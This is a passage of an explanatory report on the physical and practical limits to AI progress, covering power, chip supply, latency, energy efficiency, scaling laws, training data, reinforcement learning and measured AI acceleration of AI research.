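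Developers can afford inefficient generators because chips cost so much more than electricity. By Patel's figures, doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from about $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. Generator orders are weaker evidence than working generators. Patel also acknowledged that labour is a severe constraint. A 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people during construction. At that rate, 100 GW would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects builders to need fewer people on site as factories assemble larger sections of each data centre. Local opposition aside, developers can therefore ease the power bottleneck within a few years by spending more.

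### Chip manufacturing

In 2024, AI chip production was limited by the supply of fast memory and by packaging, which joins that memory to processors. Silicon wafers were plentiful. Epoch AI calculated that the two million H100s expected that year would use only about 5% of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip.

Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) report in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that the packaging shortage has eased, but wafers have become scarce because all the main AI chips are moving to TSMC's N3 process. AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, and they forecast 86% in 2027. Until now, AI companies could expand by taking capacity from phones and personal computers, but soon there will be little left to take. TSMC needs new cleanrooms before it can install more machines, so Chiam and colleagues expect it to fall short of demand for two years, however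 much customers offer to pay.

Later in the decade, Patel expects the limit to come from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips. His estimate runs as follows:

1. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, each of which passes through an EUV machine about 20 times. With memory and other chips, the total is about two million passes.
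2. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of chips a year therefore occupies about three and a half machines.
3. The industry has 250 to 300 machines. ASML makes about 70 a year and may reach slightly more than 100 by 2030, for a total of about 700.
4. If all 700 worked for AI, they could produce about 200 GW of chips a year.

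If one developer obtained a quarter of the 200 GW, it could carry out a training run of about 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP with Nvidia's current Blackwell chips. This assumes that it trains a single model on all of them for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. A rack of these chips can perform about 1.8 × 10^17 operations a second, at 16-bit precision, on roughly 130 kilowatts. The result is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, although it leaves the developer none of that year's chips for serving customers. Better chips would raise the figure.

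The 200 GW ceiling is uncertain in both directions. Some of the EUV machines will still be needed to make chips for phones and computers, which would lower it, but Patel's estimate ignores improvements in the machines' speed, which would raise it. The ceiling also depends on how much demand suppliers expect. The EUV machines that support a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion, so customers could easily pay ASML to expand. But ASML's machines depend on more than ten thousand suppliers, including the specialists who make their mirrors, and many of these companies have lived through busts and don't expect demand on this scale. Money can ease this bottleneck too, but far more slowly than it can increase the supply of power.

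The chip shortage also weakens Elon Musk's case for putting data centres in orbit. Solar power is nearly free there, but as Patel points out, orbital data centres would need the same scarce chips. Technicians also have to remove or reseat about 15% of newly installed Blackwell chips, which would be much harder in space.

### Memory bandwidth and links between chips

A processor can only work on data that has reached it. Large models run on many chips at once, and the connections get slower with distance. Patel estimates that data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. Making a processor ten times faster at arithmetic would therefore help little if its data arrived no faster.

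Better connections between chips can bring large gains. Patel compared Blackwell with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. TSMC makes both with similar technology. Blackwell can do two or three times as much arithmetic, but it was about 20 times as fast at running two large Chinese models at a speed suitable for users. Patel also doubts that older factories could make up for a shortage of advanced chips, because spreading a model across more of their weaker chips would send more of its data over slow links.

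In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that rates chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute alone grew 2.6-fold, according to its *AI scaling*. So bandwidth has not held back this growth so far. But fast memory takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, as Chiam and colleagues note, so faster chips add to the manufacturing shortage.

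Links between data centres are easier to improve. When several sites train one model together, they must exchange updates after every batch of data. For a model with 16 trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), Epoch AI calculated that each exchange would take about five seconds through a single 2024 network switch. That would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Sites can raise this limit by installing many switches in parallel and laying more fibre, which costs little compared with the chips.

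The problem is harder inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimates that moving data begins to limit training at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI had listed. The paper also estimates that training reaches what Epoch AI calls a latency wall at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

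### Delay within a training run

During training, the system processes a batch of data, adjusts the model's parameters, and only then starts the next batch. Within each batch, data passes through the model one layer at a time, forwards and then backwards. Extra chips can process more data at once, but they can't remove these sequential steps.

Epoch AI estimated the shortest time for each step on existing hardware. A layer requires eight matrix multiplications per batch. Each takes at least 14 microseconds, including the time chips need to share results, so a layer takes about 110 microseconds. After adding a small allowance for further delays, Epoch AI found that the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters.

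Such a model would be trained on about 1.4 × 10^16 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens each. A nine-month run would allow a tenth of a second per batch, enough time for about 840 layers. The whole run would take about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Slower communication between servers lowers this limit to about 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

The limit rises if engineers reduce the delays. The time a training run takes is proportional to the number of layers times the number of batches. Epoch AI assumes that the number of layers grows with the cube root of a model's size (*N*) and that data grows in proportion to *N*, so with a fixed batch size, time grows as *N*^(4/3). Compute grows as *N*^2. Halving the delay per layer therefore allows about 2.8 times as much compute in the same time. The gain is fourfold if developers can also use larger batches as models grow, which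 Epoch AI considers plausible but speculative. Developers might also connect chips more directly or use fewer layers.

The speed of light makes part of the delay a fundamental barrier. Light in a glass fibre needs about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop connecting data centres across the United States. Two trips per update would limit a 300-day run to 240 million updates, or about 6 × 10^31 FLOP at the same batch size. Developers can raise this limit by putting the data centres closer together. The limit also depends on the training method.

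Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the latency limit is 6,000 to 200,000 times larger. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would reach the limit between five and eight years after Grok 4.

The latency wall applies to a single training run and does not stop developers from running more copies of a finished model or letting each copy work for longer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that AI's gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including this use of extra compute when a model answers.

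### Landauer's limit

Physics also sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information must release heat. Before erasure, the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one. This reduces its entropy, a measure of the number of possible states, by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must absorb at least this much energy as heat:

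E = k T ln 2

At a room temperature (*T*) of 300 kelvin, the minimum energy to erase one bit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A Blackwell rack uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, or more than 200 million times as much. This ratio overstates the room for improvement, because an operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-18 joules, and the rack uses about 240,000 times as much.

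Ordinary chips can't get close to Landauer's limit, partly because heat makes electrons move at random, and a signal with that little energy would be lost in the noise. The chance that noise flips a bit falls roughly as e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the signal's energy. A chip with 100 billion transistors that switch a billion times a second would switch about 10^28 times in three years. Keeping the expected number of errors in that time to about one requires about 64 *kT* per signal, roughly 90 times Landauer's limit.

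Wires use much more energy. Sending a bit along a millimetre of wire on a chip takes about 10^-13 joules at typical voltages, because the wire has to be charged and discharged. That is more than 30 million times Landauer's limit, just to move the bit. Engineers can reduce the energy by lowering the voltage, but transistors then leak more current when switched off. At room temperature, lowering a transistor's switching threshold by 60 millivolts can increase the leakage as much as tenfold.

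*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up the energy for switching, wires and leakage to estimate the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the type of circuit in almost all present chips. Its central estimate is about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of chips used in AI had risen about 1.28-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, chips would reach the CMOS limit in the mid-2040s.

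Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that erased almost nothing could in principle use less energy. Such reversible computers would keep enough information to undo each step, but they would have to run slowly to save energy, and nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips. Cooling a computer lowers the limit, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the lower limit saves.

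### Comparison with the brain

A human brain uses about 20 watts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He considered values from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and even higher ones possible. Dividing the brain's power by its equivalent speed gives the energy per operation, which can then be compared with the Blackwell rack's 7 × 10^-13 joules:

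| Operations per second equivalent to a brain | Brain's energy per operation | Rack's energy per operation, relative to the brain's |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 × 10^-12 joules | 0.36 times |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^-14 joules | 36 times |
| 10^17 | 2 × 10^-16 joules | 3,600 times |

On the central estimate, chips use 36 times as much energy as the brain. But the brain's efficiency is so uncertain that chips may already be more efficient or thousands of times less efficient. The rack's figure also assumes the rack runs at peak speed, which it rarely does, and leaves out the energy for cooling the building.

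The comparison can't show that AI running at 10^15 operations a second would match a person, because Carlsmith's estimate assumes software that people may not yet know how to write. The figure is an estimate of how much computing would be enough to do the same tasks as the brain. The brain doesn't perform 10^15 separate arithmetic operations a second, so the energy per operation is only a way of expressing that estimate.

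It also leaves out learning. A brain running at 10^15 operations a second for 20 years would perform about 6 × 10^23 operations. Training Grok 4 took about 800 times as many. This gap comes from how the system learns, so a chip as efficient as the brain would not close it.

The comparison suggests that the cost of energy is unlikely to keep AI from becoming transformative. On the central estimate of 10^15 operations a second, a Blackwell rack would use about 720 watts for the equivalent of one brain. At the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that US data centres paid in 2024, according to Epoch AI, this costs about six cents an hour. On the high estimate of 10^17, it costs about six dollars. The hardware costs more, at about $4 million a rack. Over four years of use, that comes to about 63 cents an hour for the equivalent of one brain on the central estimate and $63 on the high one. Karnofsky's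 test requires AI at roughly the cost of human workers, so on the high estimate the cost of chips would matter far more than the cost of power.

### How far away the limits are

AI could meet a physical barrier even though Landauer's limit is far off, because the limits of present chip technology are much closer and exponential growth can close a large gap quickly. AI now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. If the figure is 30 GW, using all the electricity the world generates, about 3,500 GW on average, would multiply AI's power supply by a little over 100. Chips at the CMOS limit would do about 200 times as much computation per watt as today's. Together these would allow roughly 23,000 times today's compute.

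Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would multiply 23,000-fold in about 11 years, so even with unlimited money, growth at the present rate would have to end in the late 2030s unless the world generated much more electricity or adopted a different kind of chip. Nobody knows how much compute transformative AI would require, and therefore whether this limit would prevent it.

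Cost would probably slow growth before then. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay from 2025, extrapolates the price of the largest training systems to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and treats the second figure as implausible unless AI has had a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years.

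Commenters on the essay thought this too pessimistic. One expected chip production and design to keep improving fast enough for growth by a factor of about 1.56 a year, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17. Another noted that competition could eliminate much of Nvidia's profit margin. The essayist replied that this would save less than three years, since the margin can disappear only once.

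Land and materials can also cause delays. Solar farms produce roughly ten watts per square metre on average, so 100 GW would require about 10,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Lebanon. The United States has the space, but building that much would take years and require panels, batteries and transformers. Gas plants need less land but more pipelines. A very large expansion of gas power has a precedent, as the country added about 250 GW of capacity over the decade from 2000 to 2010.

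Better algorithms are the strongest reason to think these limits will matter less. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if investment stopped growing, cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms would cut the compute cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They caution that more advanced AI may need much more compute for each task, which would offset some of the savings. A shortage of compute for experiments could also slow algorithmic progress.

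New hardware could raise these limits. Optical links could carry data with less energy than copper wires, and chips that compute where they store data would move less of it. But new hardware can take years to reach mass production. ASML had working EUV lithography machines in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get them there. If other hardware takes as long, a new kind of chip that works in a laboratory in 2030 might add little to the world's compute before the second half of the 2030s.

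## Experiments and capability measurements

Even if developers get the chips and power they want, the benefit depends on how much each increase in compute improves AI. Researchers have measured this directly since about 2020 and found steeply diminishing returns by one measure and very fast progress by others.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, data and size. For language models, the error usually measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Some of this error is irreducible, because nobody can always guess the next word. The rest falls as a power of compute:

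reducible error = constant × compute^(−a)

If *a* is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible error by only 11%. Halving the error takes about a million times (2^20) as much compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that would take between eight and nine years. If budgets stopped growing and compute rose only 1.4-fold a year as chips got cheaper, it would take about 41 years.

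Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), but they fitted total error, including the irreducible part. Hoffmann and colleagues separated out that part in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and their fit implies an exponent of about 0.15 for reducible error. At that exponent, halving the reducible error takes roughly 90 times as much compute, or about three years if compute grows fivefold a year. The exponent strongly affects any forecast with dates. But with either exponent, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by a constant percentage, so the formula describes a slowdown with no barrier.

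A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* gives the usual explanation for why returns diminish but don't stop. The world contains a huge number of individually rare things, so a model that has learned what appears once in every hundred billion tokens can still learn what appears once in every trillion.

A small fall in error can make a model much more useful, partly because errors accumulate over a long task. Suppose a task fails if any step goes wrong, and every step has the same independent chance of error:

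| Chance of error at each step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps the model can finish half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 34 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 |

Halving the chance of error doubles the length of task that the model can finish half the time. Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the table overstates how often they fail, but small differences in accuracy still compound. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that most people find easy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts, and by 29.4 points when a model had to answer four related questions correctly four times each.

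Average error also doesn't show where a model has improved. Most words in a text are easy to predict, so the average may hardly change while the model gets much better at the few that matter, such as the result of a calculation.

No established formula converts prediction error into useful ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. If each equal gain in ability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, ability rises by a constant amount each year until growth in effective compute slows, and then rises more slowly. The researchers think the actual relationship could lie anywhere between these two.

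### The supply of text

Scaling laws assume that data grows with compute. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repetition, and expected developers to use it all sometime between 2026 and 2032.

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that newer designs use up text faster. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. This saves compute, but making the best use of a given amount of compute then takes more text. The essay estimates that a very sparse model might need 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 in the 2022 scaling law. At that ratio, a model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens. Two open models from 2025, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, used 36 to 40 trillion.

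Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. The essay cites a 2023 experiment in which using the same text up to about five times worked nearly as well as having five times as much text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. If so, repeating existing text could roughly supply the 400 trillion tokens. A model trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which the essay expected by 2028 or 2029, would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion repeated 14 times.

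One commenter objected that the experiment used less than a trillion tokens. A much larger collection may already explain the same ideas many times in different words, so repeating it may help less. The essayist replied that quality matters too, because in the same experiment, using the better half of a dataset twice worked better than using all of it once.

Models can also learn from text that other models produce. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first model's output, and so on. Rare material disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

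Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this remedy more fully in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, *n*. If they kept everything, the error was instead proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds about 1.64, so the error stays bounded however many generations follow. Small models of text, images and molecules also degraded when synthetic data replaced the original data, and remained stable when it was added to the original data. Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, so adding synthetic data is closer to what they do. But avoiding collapse doesn't show that synthetic data can make up for the missing human text.

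Later experiments found that synthetic text can replace some ordinary web text in training. Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Training only on web text that another model had rephrased was no better than training only on ordinary web text. With large data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same error five to ten times faster. Training on textbook-style synthetic text alone gave worse results.

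To train AI agents, developers can build simulated tasks instead of relying on more text. The Chinese company DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 simulated environments to train its V3.2 model in 2025. Training only in these environments improved the model's scores on separate tests of tool use, while training only on coding and search did not. Genewein and colleagues think such self-generated experience might get developers past the data shortage fairly smoothly. The shortage of human text therefore looks more like a bottleneck than a fundamental barrier, at least for skills that developers can train and score in simulations.

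### Returns to reinforcement learning

Simulated tasks are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method became a large part of language-model training after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning scales badly.

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much a model can learn per token from predicting human text and from reinforcement learning. In text prediction, every token provides a correction. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate tens of thousands of tokens or more before it receives a signal of success or failure, which carries at most one bit of information. Ord estimated that this makes reinforcement learning between a thousand and a million times less efficient in its use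 of information, and that the problem worsens as tasks get longer.

He then examined charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and later models. Letting a model think for 100 times as long raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. By his reading, getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much training. He estimated that matching the gain from one generation of GPT models would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

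Ord thought the early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because it started as a tiny part of the training budget. Once it costs as much as the initial training on text, increasing it another tenfold makes the whole budget five and a half times as large. xAI reported in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached that point. Developers would then have to rely on having models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

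*Slowdown After 2028* raised a different doubt, that reinforcement learning might mostly bring out abilities the model already had. In one experiment, models trained this way did better than the same models before that training when each had only a few attempts at a problem. With more attempts, the earlier versions overtook them, at between 8 and 400 attempts depending on the test.

Several results count against these arguments. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer and found that it solved some problems it had failed on every attempt before that training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure the returns to training compute. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, and some changes of method raised the level at which the curve flattened. Diminishing returns to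 one method therefore don't set a limit for reinforcement learning in general. Ord also compares the amount of information but not its value, and learning that a program works may be worth far more than learning which word came next.

Models released in the following year did not show the slowdown that Ord's argument suggested. Reinforcement learning continued to drive gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers were also changing their base models, data and tools, so these gains don't measure the return to reinforcement learning alone. According to the same report, the method is harder to apply to tasks where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction, and models remain weaker at them.

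### The record since 2025

In late 2024, press reports quoted unnamed employees of leading AI companies who said that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. Some observers took this as the start of a plateau. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best model answered 8% of its expert-level questions correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the exam. Some of the improvement came from tools, which only the newer model could use.

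The evidence from mathematics is stronger, because the answers could not have been in a model's training data. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Other computer-checked results of 2026 include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Genewein and colleagues also list a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in finite time. In 2025, *Slowdown After 2028* found no public evidence that reasoning training extended far beyond competition mathematics and coding, but it now extends to research mathematics, at least.

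METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 managed tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the leading models could finish tasks that take about a working week. That is roughly a 600-fold increase in 32 months, although METR changed its set of tasks during that period. The time horizon's doubling time has fallen from seven months to about 3.6.

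Time horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. This horizon had also grown, from under ten minutes a year earlier.

### Consistency, vision and judgement

The models that produce new mathematics still fail some questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 such questions in 136 groups of four. Each group tests one skill, with small changes of detail between questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question and calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each.

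The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but on average met the stricter standard for only 86% of the groups. About half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Failing one question in a group was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others, so most models seemed to have the skill but apply it unreliably.

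Visual mistakes, mostly misjudged positions or miscounted objects, caused 73% of the wrong answers. Longer thinking did little to reduce them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score under the strict standard rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, found that eight models all failed the same 16% of its 2,876 items in all three runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had not yet been included. Because models from different developers failed the same items, extra attempts alone would not fix the problem.

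Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had defeated at least one earlier model and that at least three out of four people had solved, so these scores don't measure how often models fail on easy tasks in general. Even after this selection, people answered only 91% of the original questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, a person would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time, so the strict standard would be hard for people too.

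The scores are also rising quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 met the strict standard for 50% of the groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, met it for 74%. If perception and consistency keep improving at close to this rate, they are unlikely to be a fundamental barrier. Errors could still delay automation, because a company can't leave a model unsupervised if it gets one answer in thirty wrong and mistakes are expensive.

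Poor judgement may be a more persistent weakness. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

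New employees also improve as they learn an organisation's habits and hear which of their mistakes matter. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it must rely on notes and whatever fits in its context window. In December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this was why companies were spending so much to train models in particular skills, such as using spreadsheets. He reasoned that most of that training would be pointless if models could learn on the job as people do.

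Common tests reveal little about how well a model would work in the same job for months. *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of separate questions, and METR's tasks, though much longer, don't cover months of work in one job. A model could therefore score highly on both and still fail Karnofsky's test for transformative AI, which requires the ability to do most full-time jobs.

### AI's effect on AI research

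Growth models of automated research depend on how much AI already speeds up its own development, and companies have begun to publish estimates. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models.

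The share of research work done by AI doesn't measure how fast research is going, since researchers may still have to wait just as long for experiments to finish. Counts of code have the same problem. One commenter on an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

Staff surveys are also unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR cited the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and people's difficulty in judging their own speed.

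In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single, easily scored task. It also compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much either one speeds up work compared with using no AI.

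METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

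METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. These findings are the best evidence so far that AI is offsetting diminishing returns to research. But Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

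By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same autumn, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

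These statements could all be true. AI may contribute a lot to Google's research but only keep progress on its earlier trend, because harder problems absorb the extra effort. Anthropic may also have automated more of its work. It's equally possible that the companies differ mainly in how they measure progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) takes a middle position. OpenAI said AI could now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but expected overall progress to rise less than its measures of coding and experiments because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

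Choosing what to do next is one such bottleneck. The Next Web reports on an internal Anthropic experiment in which Claude had to pick the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that research judgement is improving too, although METR's failed test designs show that it remains uneven.

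### Detecting a slowdown

A test score can flatten because models have answered nearly every question, even if AI is improving as fast as ever. Claude Fable 5.2 can't gain another 66 points on *Humanity's Last Exam* because fewer than 26 remain. Indexes that combine many tests partly solve this problem by adding harder tests as models approach the maximum score on older ones. METR has likewise added longer tasks, but it has to estimate how long some of them would take people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

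Scores can also keep rising while progress on judgement or learning at work slows, because developers concentrate on skills that tests can mark. None of the measures of acceleration at Anthropic would show this slowdown, since they mostly cover tasks with clear answers.

Published results could also show no obvious slowdown for years after inputs stop growing. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if growth in compute slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not look obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn to use their largest systems. The same commenter guessed that if all hiring and growth in compute stopped at once, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed.

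Company data can give earlier warning because it includes models the public hasn't seen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when its internal models are included. But companies choose what to measure and disclose. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

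Lorica reports that METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an imminent slowdown at Anthropic, but the company redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge which of them would matter after that year.

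## Impossibility arguments and the example of the brain

Measurements of present AI can't show whether a fundamental barrier lies ahead. The human brain is the main reason to think that none does. A brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so physics permits such objects, though this doesn't show that people can build one.

### What the brain establishes

Chalmers gave two reasons to think that people can build human-level AI. The first is that they could copy the brain. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will be human-level AI. He used "machine" to mean a system of parts that interact according to laws, as every other organ of the body appears to be. He used "emulation" to mean a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The second reason is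 that people could repeat what evolution did. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, but since only intelligent beings can ask where they came from, they would always find themselves on one of those planets. The existence of people is therefore little evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours. In his reply to critics, Chalmers accepted that such doubts made the evolutionary argument secondary, and he relied mainly on emulation.

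Copying the brain avoids this problem, but it could be slow. Chalmers expected that people could simulate brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for the cells' remaining internal structure and the brain's overall organisation, and a further century for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He also thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would come by some route before 2100.

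Neither argument shows that a particular method, budget or century will be enough. A computer can quickly prove that a 600-digit number isn't prime, yet finding its factors with the best published methods could take an ordinary computer longer than the age of the universe. Similarly, a well-known theorem guarantees that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. As Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, it doesn't guarantee that training on a finite amount of data will find that network.

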